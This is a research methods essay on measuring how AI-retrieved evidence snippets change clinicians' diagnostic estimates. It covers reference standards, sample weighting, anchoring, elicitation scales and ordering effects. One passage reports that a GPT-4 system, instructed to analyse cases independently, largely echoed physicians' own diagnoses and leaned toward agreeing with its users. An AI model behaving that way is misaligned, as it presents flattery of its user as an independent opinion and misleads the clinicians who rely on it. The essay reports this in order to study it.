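Codes also miss diagnoses. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) reports that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III, the database behind the intensive care study, are under-recorded by up to 35%. Accuracy also varies by disease. In *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, discharge codes identified 84% of the COVID-19 pneumonias that reviewers had confirmed, but reviewers confirmed only 33% of the coded heart attacks. Adding more codes to find missing cases brings in false ones. *The incidence of radiologically verified community-acquired pneumonia requiring hospitalisation in adults* included 1,084 episodes coded as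 chronic obstructive lung disease, and only 18% of them showed pneumonia on imaging. MIMIC's codes also have no timestamps, so researchers can't tell whether a coded pneumonia was present at the cut-off.

A later test can provide a diagnosis that depends less on what doctors wrote. But only patients whose doctors ordered the test have a result, and they differ from other patients. Of the 659 cases that Zhao and colleagues studied, 84% were pneumonia. A snippet study restricted to such patients would reveal little about judgements of unlikely diagnoses, where a misleading snippet could raise an estimate the most. Test results also need interpretation. In 117 of the 553 pneumonia cases, the laboratory found no virus or bacterium, and physicians diagnosed pneumonia from the white cells in the fluid and the lack of another explanation.

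Those physicians formed a panel. Two of them read each record independently, a third settled disagreements without seeing the first two answers, and the whole panel discussed any question on which all three differed. A panel can weigh notes, tests and the response to treatment together, and it can answer the same question as the annotators. In a snippet study, its members should not see the annotators' estimates, the snippets or the model's predicted risks. Panels are slow, and their members know how the illness turned out, so they can give an early hint too much weight. They also cannot recover a diagnosis that nobody tested for or wrote about.

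Some researchers use a panel only where the codes are uninformative. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis* used codes to label breathless emergency patients, but three emergency physicians reviewed all 1,070 visits coded only as breathlessness. They used data from the next 30 days to look for missed heart failure, pneumonia and flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Reviewing only these visits saves work but leaves wrong codes for specific diseases unchecked. A panel is the best choice for a study as small as the intensive care one, which had 24 cases, because blinded reviewers can assess every case using the later test results.

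### Samples with extra positive cases

If one patient in 20 has a diagnosis, a sample of 24 will contain about one such patient. Researchers therefore often increase the share of positive cases. McInerney and colleagues removed patients who had none of the three conditions until each remaining case had a 50% chance of having at least one. This makes better use of annotators' time, but it changes precision.

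Zhao and colleagues reported that doctors had a high suspicion of pneumonia (70% or more) in 65% of the patients who had it and 28% of those who did not. The table applies these rates to groups in which pneumonia is more or less common.

| Share of patients with pneumonia | Share of high-suspicion patients who have it |
| --- | --- |
| 84% (as observed) | 92% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 37% |

The doctors are equally good at telling patients apart in all three rows. Their recall stays at 65%.

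To undo the enrichment, researchers can weight each case by how common its kind is outside the study:

weight = share of such patients in the ordinary population / share in the sample

Suppose 20% of ordinary patients have pneumonia, but researchers choose a sample of 100 cases in which 50 have it. Each positive case gets a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and each negative case gets 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If annotators judge pneumonia likely in 33 of the positive cases and 14 of the negative ones, the raw precision is 33 out of 47, or 70%. After weighting, the 33 count as 13.2 and the 14 count as 22.4, so the precision falls to 13.2 out of 35.6, or 37%. Weighting also makes the result noisier, since an average over these 100 weighted cases is about as reliable as one over 74 unweighted cases.

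When a study covers several diagnoses, each case's weight depends on how researchers selected it. In the intensive care study, a patient with only cancer belonged to the positive half and would keep the lower weight even in the analysis of pneumonia. Three of the seven sessions with a changed estimate involved patients with none of the three labels, and these would count for more after weighting.

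Weighting cannot correct the annotators' own expectations. Someone used to wards where 20% of patients have pneumonia will start too low in a sample where half do, and may drift upward after noticing how many cases are positive. The gap between 20% and 50% is as large as the effect of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4. McInerney and colleagues describe a simple correction for their model, which is to reset the baseline b to the log odds in the ordinary population. This works because adding positive cases does not change what each snippet should contribute. Researchers can't reset an annotator's baseline, but they can tell all annotators the proportion of positive cases at the outset so that everyone starts from the same figure. The shift in an annotator's estimate after seeing a snippet should be less affected than the estimate itself, since the snippet's likelihood ratio is the same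 whatever the starting point.

### When the model influences the reference

The answers used to judge a system should not depend on that system. In the intensive care study they did, because Flan-T5 generated both the snippets and the labels. If it repeated its sepsis error and treated "rule out pneumonia" as a diagnosis of pneumonia in text from both before and after a cut-off, the resulting snippet could lead an annotator to diagnose pneumonia wrongly, and the label would count that diagnosis as correct.

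Asking clinicians to check the labels is only a partial remedy, because people who review a model's answers tend to keep them. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence of this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They asked 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, to mark the medical terms in clinical notes and match each to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The task tested labelling, not diagnosis. In one stage, software had already marked many of the terms, and the researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Clinicians who also saw wrongly marked passages kept an average of 33% of those passages. Ten clinicians accepted the concept "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent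 cough.

The suggestions also made clinicians less likely to add terms that the software had missed. Clinicians with suggestions marked a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without. Only three clinicians worked without suggestions in this stage, but comparisons with each person's earlier work showed the same pattern. The share of missed terms that clinicians found fell by an average of 12% among those who now had suggestions and rose by 4% among the others. The clinicians with suggestions did not notice the effect, and all of them said that the marked terms had made the remaining ones easier to tag. Clinicians' tendency to accept wrong labels was also unrelated to their skill. The clinician who accepted the largest share of wrong labels (58%) had earlier been more accurate than average.

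Clinicians in the intensive care study checked the labels in the same way, by looking at a diagnosis the model had extracted and saying whether it was right. The 80% precision may therefore be somewhat too high.

A recent study of pathology reports found much less influence. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a reference set from 893 reports. Two pathologists edited a language model's draft annotations for each report, and a third settled disagreements. The same two pathologists also annotated 196 of the reports without drafts. Across 93 comparisons of agreement with and without drafts, kappa changed by an average of 0.015. It rose in 14, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 72. The researchers conclude that the drafts did not systematically pull the pathologists' answers toward the model's, an effect called anchoring.

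That is reassuring for this task, where the report usually states the answer, such as a tumour's grade. A clinician judging whether a breathless patient has pneumonia could be swayed more easily. The pathologists may also have remembered reports from one round to the next, and the final reference still uses the versions that began as drafts. An unchanged kappa also does not prove that the answers stayed the same, because two people can agree just as often but on different answers.

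### What agreement can and cannot reveal

If clinicians working without a model can't agree on whether a patient had heart failure, no scoring method will make the reference diagnosis reliable. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the annotators may all have accepted the same wrong suggestion from a model.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed how large this effect can be. They asked 410 crowdworkers, not clinicians, to label themes in recorded community conversations, with five people on each passage. All five applied only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they could not see its suggestions, and 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. GPT-4's measured accuracy also rose, although its answers were the same. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79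 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, two experts judged whether sentences supported 51 statements that language models had extracted. They agreed on 92% but had a kappa of only 0.29, because nearly all the statements were correct and chance would have produced high agreement. A sample with extra positive cases can therefore have a higher kappa than an ordinary one even if the annotators are no more reliable. The experts had agreed on only 55% before they adopted written rules, and shared rules can raise agreement even if the rules are wrong.

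To detect shared anchoring, researchers need either some annotators who never see the model's answers or some deliberate errors in the suggestions, so that they can count how many of the errors annotators accept. It is simpler to prevent the problem by having people answer first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling text in several languages, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had given their own, and the model identified some examples that they had overlooked. A diagnostic panel could likewise record its own answer before considering any diagnosis the model proposes, and keep both versions.

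## Asking for the estimate before and after

Once researchers have cases and reference diagnoses, they need two estimates from each annotator, and any difference between the two should come only from what the annotator saw in between. The list of diagnoses, the scale and the point when the first answer becomes final all affect which changes the study can detect.

### Which diagnoses to ask about

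Asking how likely cancer is will make an annotator think about cancer, even if nothing in the record suggests it. If researchers ask only about diagnoses for which the system found evidence, the questions reveal what the system found. The intensive care study avoided this by asking about the same three diagnoses for every patient. With a fixed list, researchers can also check whether estimates rise for diagnoses the snippets do not support. Such a rise would mean annotators were responding to something other than the text.

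A fixed list can hide the error these systems are meant to prevent, which is never thinking of the diagnosis at all. To measure this error, researchers can have annotators write down the diagnoses they are considering before they see the list. An annotator who left out pulmonary oedema and then rated it at 30% probably needed the list to think of it. Annotators should know that their percentages don't have to add up to 100, since a patient can have pneumonia and pulmonary oedema at once.

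Clinicians tend to answer carelessly when they are asked about a long list of findings. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists judged 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, using a slider for each finding that started at 0% and moved in steps of 10%. About three quarters of the answers were 0%. Most of the findings really were absent, but the researchers could not tell a considered 0% from an untouched slider. It is safer to ask about a few diagnoses, start each scale blank and require an answer.

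### Three levels or a percentage

Suppose an annotator uses "unlikely" for anything below 30%, "somewhat likely" for 30% to 70%, and "very likely" for anything above 70%. The table shows how this three-level scale would record three changes in the annotator's private estimate.

| First estimate | Second estimate | Recorded on three levels | Shift in percentage points | Shift in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
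| 35% | 55% | No change | +20 | +0.82 |
| 72% | 95% | No change | +23 | +2.00 |
| 28% | 32% | Unlikely to somewhat likely | +4 | +0.19 |

An annotator who goes from 35% to 55% has treated the snippet as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and now thinks the patient probably has the diagnosis. The three-level scale doesn't record this change, though it does record the move from 28% to 32%, which hardly matters. The intensive care study may therefore have missed more changes than the eight it recorded.

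Percentages are noisier than a three-level scale. People round to the nearest 5 or 10, and someone who answers the same question twice with no new information may say 35% and then 40%. But researchers can average out this noise over many cases, while they can't recover a change that the scale never recorded. They can also convert percentages into three levels later to compare their results with an older study, but they can't turn three levels back into percentages.

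Steps of 10% are too coarse near the ends of the scale, where a rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by more than five. Letting annotators type any whole number from 1 to 99 solves this. The range excludes 0 and 100 because their log odds are infinite.

### Confidence and the first answer

A percentage already expresses how sure the annotator is of the diagnosis, so a separate question about confidence is useful only if it asks how firmly the annotator holds that estimate. Two annotators might both say 50%, one after finding good evidence on both sides and the other after reading only three of the 26 reports. A snippet is more likely to be new to the second annotator, who hasn't read the other 23.

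There is some evidence that a separate question can pick up doubts that a percentage misses. Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists whether they would want a second opinion on each finding from a colleague. Some radiologists saw the AI's answer from the start, and others only after giving their own. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the first group wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases and the second group in 6%. Yet both groups gave these findings almost the same average likelihood, 75% and 77%. The gap in second opinions could easily be chance, since the standard errors were 4 and 3 points and some radiologists never asked for one. Adding a confidence question would also double the number of answers an annotator gives, from 6 per case to 12 in a study of three diagnoses, so researchers may prefer to ask only about the diagnosis they care about most.

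The annotator should read the record and submit a final first estimate before seeing any of the model's output. This includes the overall risk and even the number of snippets, since a long list suggests that the system found something. The software should timestamp the estimate and block later edits.

Researchers also have to decide whether to display the first estimate when they ask for the second. If they hide it, an annotator who misremembers 35% as 40% will seem to have changed their judgement slightly. Displaying it may make the annotator more reluctant to change it, but is probably better in a single sitting, because a different number is then more likely to be a deliberate change.

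### A second estimate or a question about change

Asking the original question again and subtracting the first estimate from the second is a more reliable way to measure change than asking whether the evidence "impacted" the first estimate, as the intensive care study did. The biostatistician Lumley (2022) says the same of opinion polls, where repeating a question over time detects change much better than asking people whether their opinion has changed. He adds that keeping the same question can conflict with asking the best one. Researchers should test the wording beforehand, because they can't improve it between the two estimates.

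Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, used surveys of the American public to measure how badly the direct question can fail. In one survey, people read about a Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation affected their support for him, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment in which only some people read about the accusation before rating their support on a seven-point scale. Reading about it changed Democrats' average support by 0.02 points and lowered Republicans' by 2 points. The direct question had therefore wrongly suggested that the accusation affected Democrats' support more than Republicans'.

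Graham and Coppock compared the direct question with such experiments 20 times, using ten pieces of information and two parties. The direct question got the direction of the effect wrong 12 times. They also asked people for two ratings, one as if they knew the information and one as if they did not, and took the difference. This method got the direction wrong 3 times, and in two of those cases, according to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, neither method could distinguish the effect from zero. Some of the other true effects were also tiny, so getting their direction right was partly luck. Clinicians estimating a probability may do better than voters judging a politician, but the reasons for the failure could apply to clinicians too.

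One reason is that people answer a different question from the one they were asked. The Democrats in the survey probably used the question to say that they disliked the legislator. Similarly, an annotator who thinks a snippet is good evidence, or that the patient clearly has pneumonia, may say yes to a question about impact without having changed their estimate. Letting people state their opinion first reduced claims of change by 10 percentage points, so an annotator who has already given an estimate is somewhat less likely to make this mistake.

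Memory causes the opposite error. Graham and Coppock cite long-term studies in which people remembered their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they had been. An annotator who has gone from 35% to 55% may honestly remember thinking the chances were "about even" all along, and answer that the evidence made no difference.

Politeness and the wish to seem consistent also bias answers in opposite directions. Annotators may say yes, the evidence changed their judgement, to please the people who built the system, especially if those people are in the room, or say no to avoid admitting that their first answer was poor. Researchers don't know which motive is stronger, so they can't correct the answers afterwards. Asking for a second estimate doesn't rule out either bias, since an annotator can repeat the old number to look consistent or raise it to be helpful. But an annotator who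 wants to please must then make up a number, which takes more effort than saying yes.

After recording the second estimate, researchers can still ask clinicians directly which snippet mattered most. The answer is a clue to what caused the change they have already measured.

### One sitting, two sittings or different clinicians

Two studies from 2026 show how the time between the estimates affects the results. Both tested an AI's suggested diagnosis, not evidence from a patient's notes.

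In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected both answers on the same day. They asked 42 orthopaedic physicians to diagnose 40 rare diseases from short written descriptions, without reference books. The physicians then saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's main diagnosis, five alternatives and brief rationale, and diagnosed the same cases again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a language model from 2025. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones.

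In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 eardrum images. After a three-month washout period, meant to let them forget the cases, the clinicians diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with an AI's classification. Accuracy rose from 79% to 90% among professors and from 54% to 87% among junior trainees.

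| Main diagnosis, first to second answer | Same day (Li and colleagues) | Three months apart (Yi and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong to right | 435 (26%) | 384 (30%) |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 46 (4%) |
| Right both times | 808 (48%) | 787 (61%) |
| Wrong both times | 437 (26%) | 83 (6%) |
| All pairs of answers | 1,680 | 1,300 |

None of the orthopaedic physicians' 808 correct answers became wrong, which is surprising. The physicians may have remembered their answers from earlier in the day and repeated them. Or the model may have had little opportunity to mislead them, since it was wrong about only four diseases, and most physicians had already got those four wrong on their own. The study is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to bad advice.

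In the ear study, readers changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. The AI had given the same correct answer in 33 of these cases, so it is unlikely to have caused those changes. Yi and colleagues attribute them to the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same image twice. Readers abandoned about 4% of the correct answers that matched the AI's, which is a rough estimate of how often they abandon a right answer by chance. Some of the 384 corrections must also have happened by chance.

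Washout introduces another problem if everyone works in the same order. All 13 readers began without the AI, so anything they learned in the following three months would add to the AI's apparent benefit. Three months of training could explain part of the rise from 54% to 87%, but probably not all of it. Li and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their physicians returned to cases they had just considered. Yi and colleagues recommend having half the readers start with the AI, and Li and colleagues suggest a washout period or new cases for the second round.

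Both studies also recorded only a final diagnosis, which is even coarser than a three-level scale, so a physician who became much surer of a correct answer, or began to doubt it, counts as unchanged. Li and colleagues did not ask about confidence, but they did ask what the physicians thought of the tool. Physicians who liked the tool more did not gain more accuracy (correlation −0.06).

A washout period has a drawback for evidence snippets that it does not have for images. The ear specialists took a median of 3 seconds per image, so looking again took little time. An annotator who returns to a patient's record after three months has to reread it and may notice different notes. The difference between the two estimates then combines the effect of the snippets with the effect of reading the record differently. In a single sitting, the annotator reads the record once, so the shift is a revision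 of one judgement.

A third design shows the snippets to some clinicians and not to others, so nobody has an earlier answer to remember or feel bound by. However, clinicians differ so much from one another that this design needs many more of them. If clinicians' estimates before and after seeing the snippets have a correlation of 0.7, separate groups need between six and seven times as many clinicians as a before-and-after study to measure an average difference equally precisely.

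Researchers can combine the strengths of these designs by collecting both estimates in one sitting and assigning annotators at random to real snippets or a comparison condition. With the same correlation, comparing the groups' shifts between estimates takes 40% fewer annotators than comparing second estimates alone. However, giving a first answer may make annotators reluctant to change it.

### Whether a first answer holds back the second

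Fogliato and colleagues compared a one-step and a two-step workflow with 19 veterinary radiologists. The 11 in the one-step workflow saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other 8 gave provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle.

Radiologists who had already answered rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the one-step group. Their overall agreement with the AI was 89%, compared with 91% in the one-step group.

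The red triangles allow a sharper test, because findings that the AI scored just below 60% should resemble those it scored just above, except that only the latter had a triangle. One-step radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below 60% and 48% of those just above. Two-step radiologists, who had mostly settled their answers before any triangle appeared, reported 25% and 40%. The larger jump in the one-step group suggests that the triangle itself influenced what radiologists reported.

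This could mean that a first answer protects clinicians from undue influence or that it makes them ignore good advice, and the results suggest a little of both. For findings with a fairly reliable reference answer, one-step radiologists were more accurate than two-step radiologists when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 91% and 90%. The groups differed more in their ratings of the AI, which one-step radiologists found useful for 36% of images and two-step radiologists for 17%. With 19 participants, all these differences are uncertain. The task may also have discouraged revision, since changing an answer meant going back through a list of 33 findings.

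A larger trial found that clinicians often revised answers they had already committed to. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with clinicians. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and then saw the AI's analysis and a critique of their own analysis. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

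| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| AI after the first answer | 82% |
| AI before any answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than the other AI group on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions (interval from 1.1 to 16).

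Among physicians who had answered first, the score for these decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These total 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.) Of the 52 improvements, 29 were by two points or more on a four-point scale, while 11 of the 12 declines were by one point. The score therefore changed in at least four cases in ten. The veterinary radiologists revised fewer than one answer in a hundred, although most of their answers already agreed with the AI.

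Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. The physicians had a few cases, a written critique of their reasoning and an explicit instruction to revise or keep their answers. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the changes may have come simply from taking a second look. The trial still shows that giving a first answer doesn't always prevent physicians from changing it. A study of snippets can encourage the same openness to revision by asking for a new estimate every time, instead of letting clinicians choose whether to edit the old one.

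Researchers can also test directly whether giving a first estimate affects the second, by having some annotators answer only once, after reading the record and the snippets. If their average estimate matches the other annotators' average second estimate, giving a first answer made no detectable difference. If it is further from the first estimates than the second estimates are, the before-and-after method understates how much the snippets can change judgements.

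### When the model sees the first answer

Another possible reason the group that answered first scored lower on actionable decisions is that the physicians' answers influenced the model's analysis. Everett and colleagues had those physicians paste the case and their own answers into the AI system together. The system's instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input. The researchers noticed signs in the transcripts that it was not doing this, so they compared 29 of its analyses from each group, matched by case.

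The researchers counted how often all three of a physician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. When the AI had received the physician's answers, this happened in 48% of cases. To estimate how much overlap to expect by coincidence, they compared the same physicians' answers with analyses from the other group, which the AI had produced without seeing those answers. All three diagnoses appeared in 3% of cases in that comparison. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers decided on this comparison after the trial, and it covers only two of the six cases, but for diagnoses the difference is about 14 cases against 1.

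A language model's output depends on all the text it receives, even text it is told to ignore. Everett and colleagues point out that models trained on human ratings also tend to agree with their users. Whatever the cause, the second opinion the physicians received partly repeated their own initial judgement.

The same leak would distort a study of evidence snippets. If the system's input includes an annotator's view that pneumonia is likely, the system may select or word its snippets to support pneumonia. The annotator then sees what looks like independent confirmation, and their estimate may stay the same or rise when it should have fallen. The researchers would wrongly attribute this to the evidence in the notes.

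The surest way to keep the annotator's opinion from affecting the snippets is to generate and store them before the annotator begins, using only the patient's record and a fixed list of questions. McInerney and colleagues retrieved evidence with prompts that contained a single note and a diagnosis or risk factor, so the annotator's opinion could not affect the text. Storing the snippets also means that everyone assigned to the same version of a case sees the same words. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI sometimes suggested different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case, and in 10% of cases in the answer-first group it left out the comparison it was supposed to display.

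If the system has to respond live, the software should send the record to the model in a new session without the annotator's answers. Relying on annotators to do this is risky, because 6 of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group did not follow the procedure in every case. Some pasted in the case without their answers, and others failed to start a new conversation. Researchers can test for a leak by running the system several times on the same record, with and without an invented first estimate, and checking whether the snippets differ more between the two conditions than within them. A system meant to critique the clinician's reasoning needs the first answer, but the software can withhold it until the second estimate is saved.

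## Sorting order and displayed probabilities as confounds

Generating and storing the snippets in advance keeps the annotator's first estimate from affecting them, but the way the system displays them can still change the second estimate. The order of the snippets determines what the annotator reads, and any risk figures beside them may separately affect the estimate. In the intensive care study, every annotator saw ranked snippets and risk figures together, so a changed estimate could have come from the text, the ranking or the risk figures.

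### Four ways to rank snippets

A search of one patient's notes can return more snippets than a clinician has time to read. The full system in the intensive care study put first the snippets that it scored furthest from zero. To rank a snippet, McInerney and colleagues squared its scores for the different diagnoses and averaged them:

rank value = (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_Q²) / Q

Here a₁ is the snippet's score for the first diagnosis, and Q is the number of diagnoses, which was three. Squaring removes the minus sign, so strong evidence against pneumonia ranks as high as equally strong evidence for it. Squaring also favours one large score over several moderate ones. Take two hypothetical snippets:

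| Snippet | Scores for the three diagnoses | Mean of squares | Mean of absolute values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0, 0.1, 0 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.10 |

Snippet A comes first under the system's rule, and snippet B would come first if the system averaged absolute values. McInerney and colleagues chose squares over absolute values because they thought clinicians should see strong evidence about one diagnosis before weak evidence about several. That makes sense for a clinician deciding between diagnoses, since a snippet that raises all three equally hardly helps tell them apart.

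The rule measures how far a snippet moves the risk from that of an average patient. It ignores what the annotator already believes, so the top snippet may add nothing new. Squaring also magnifies errors. A snippet with a mistaken score of 20 gets a rank value 100 times that of a snippet with a correct score of 2. Any list that shows only the largest scores tends to select ones the model has overestimated. McInerney and colleagues name the sorting as another possible reason why the votes looked inflated. ClinicalBERT also received the search term that had found each snippet and the age of the note in days, so the same sentence could rank differently depending on the search term.

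In another arm, the researchers ranked generated snippets by the average log probability of their words, a measure of the language model's confidence in the wording. Averaging prevents long snippets from ranking low just because they are long. Suppose the model gives each word of a ten-word snippet a probability of 90%, and each word of a three-word snippet 75%. The log probabilities add up to −1.05 and −0.86, so ranking by the total would put the shorter snippet first even though the model was less sure of every word in it. The averages are −0.11 and −0.29, which put the longer one first. This ranking does not use the diagnosis scores, so a routine remark that the patient is tired can rank above a rare and important finding if its wording is easier to predict.

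McInerney and colleagues also mention ranking by date and at random, but did not have annotators try either. Putting the newest notes first suits an acute illness such as pneumonia, but could leave a record of leukaemia from years ago near the bottom of the list. It could also fill the top of the list with recent copies of a single result. A random order would show clinicians a lot of weak evidence. Of the 21 risk factors the researchers list as search terms, 13 are for cancer, including back pain and tiredness. A random order is still useful in an experiment because a snippet's content then does not affect its position.

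### Which snippets annotators saw

Annotators could ask for up to ten snippets but saw 3.2 on average, so the ranking mostly determined which ones they read. For each patient, the two arms with generated text ranked the same snippets in different orders. Annotators found snippets useful about twice as often in one arm as in the other, largely because different snippets were ranked at the top.

Seeing only the first few snippets can even reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose a search for pneumonia returns 13 correctly scored snippets, each providing independent information. Three score +1.0 and ten score −0.4. Together they add 3.0 − 4.0, or −1.0, to the log odds, which should lower a clinician's estimate from 20% to 8%. Ranking by squared scores puts the three positive snippets first. A clinician who reads only those three, and weighs each one correctly, ends at 83%. A careful reader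 who knew that the system shows the strongest evidence first would be more cautious, but still wouldn't know what the other ten snippets contained.

The arm with copied sentences had a further cut-off, because only the last 1,000 sentences of each record were ranked by score. An older diagnosis could therefore be missing even if it would have scored highly.

Near-duplicate snippets also took up some of the few places at the top. Annotators noticed 21, which the researchers left out of their results. Adding these to the 164 graded snippets gives 185, or 3.2 per session, so the reported average appears to include them. If so, about one in nine of the snippets annotators saw repeated another. Ranking by score makes repetition at the top more likely, because near-identical sentences get similar scores and end up next to each other.

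*Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic* evaluated software that lists possible diagnoses. It reports that the changes physicians made to their diagnoses were related to whether the correct diagnosis was among the software's top ten. But physicians who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were also more likely to get the software to display it prominently, so the study can't show how much of the relationship was due to rank itself.

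Two annotators who read the same three snippets in different orders may weigh them differently and so give different second estimates. Order can also change when an annotator stops, since someone who sees a decisive finding first has less reason to ask for more. If the snippets came in random order, stopping early would not bias the average estimate of annotators who weighed the evidence correctly, because the unread snippets would on average resemble the ones they had read. When the strongest snippets come first, the unread ones are systematically weaker.

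### The same facts in a different sequence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final probability. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another with a ratio of 0.5 together double the odds, whichever comes first. Experiments in the 1990s found that the order did affect physicians' judgements.

For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), Bergus, Chapman and colleagues sent a short written case to 400 family physicians and received 315 usable responses. The patient was a young woman with pain on urinating. Her history and physical examination supported a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. The study assigned half the physicians to read the history and examination first and the other half to read the laboratory results first. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) reports the physicians' estimates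 midway through the case and uses the experiment to test a theory of order effects.

| Average estimate of infection | History and examination first | Laboratory results first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the main complaint | 67% | 68% |
| After the first set of facts | 78% | 44% |
| After both sets | 51% | 59% |

The final estimates differ by 8 percentage points, although both groups had the same information. Each set of facts moved the estimate further when it came last, which psychologists call a recency effect. The history and examination raised the estimate by 15 points when they came last and by 11 points when they came first.

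In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1995), family physicians who read a patient's past medical history at the start of a case gave it much less weight than those who read it at the end, and the two groups reached markedly different conclusions about the most likely diagnosis. A snippet system that retrieves an old diagnosis after the clinician has read the current notes also puts the history last. An annotator might therefore change an estimate partly because the system moved a known fact to the end.

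In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model to explain such effects. In this model, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the contrast effect central to the model, in which negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and positive evidence raises a strong belief less.

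A simple version shows why this produces recency. Suppose a positive finding always closes 40% of the gap between the current estimate and 100%, and a negative finding always removes 40% of the current estimate. Someone who starts at 50% goes to 70% and then 42% if the positive finding comes first, but to 30% and then 58% if the negative finding comes first. Two positive findings give the same result in either order, because each closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

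This simple version fits the infection case fairly well. If we calculate the two shares from the physicians who read the history first, it predicts that the others will go from 68% to 44% and then 62%. They actually went to 44% and then 59%.

Other research supports parts of the theory. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes that the theory predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when the evidence conflicts. These effects were larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in strength, and they persisted after training.

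The model predicts a recency effect when people give an estimate after each item and a primacy effect when they give only one at the end. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, tested this with a patient who had a history of lung cancer, a new but passing neurological problem and a normal brain scan. Physicians thought a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, less likely when the cancer history came last. This recency effect appeared among both more and less experienced physicians, and even when they gave only one estimate at the end, where the model predicts primacy. Results in research on legal judgements are mixed, and Qiao and Lagnado suggest in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that differences in how people were asked may explain this. A snippet study should therefore ask for estimates in the same way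 in every arm.

The order of the snippets probably mattered little in the intensive care study, because prompting for reasons to suspect a disease returned mostly supporting evidence. Which snippets ranked highest probably mattered far more. A system that also retrieves evidence against a diagnosis would be more prone to order effects. If it shows the strongest evidence first, a weaker opposing snippet may come last and influence clinicians more than it should.

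### Risk figures beside the text

In the intensive care study, annotators saw the overall risk before the snippets, and each snippet appeared beside its vote and an odds ratio. They had to comment on the risks and votes, so they could not easily ignore either. They gave no new estimate between seeing the overall risk and reading the snippets, so the study can't show how much of any change was due to the snippets.

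The intensive care system averages the scores, so for the 13 hypothetical snippets and a baseline of 20%, it would display an overall risk of 19%. It would also display a vote of 40% beside each of the top three snippets. If an annotator moved from 20% to 40%, they could have weighed the text or simply adopted the votes. If they stayed at 20%, they could have found the text unconvincing or deferred to the overall risk.

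The overall risk can also reflect evidence that the annotator never sees. McInerney and colleagues found that the system's predictions became less accurate only when they limited it to fewer than 20 snippets. An annotator who reads three snippets is unlikely to work out where the overall risk came from.

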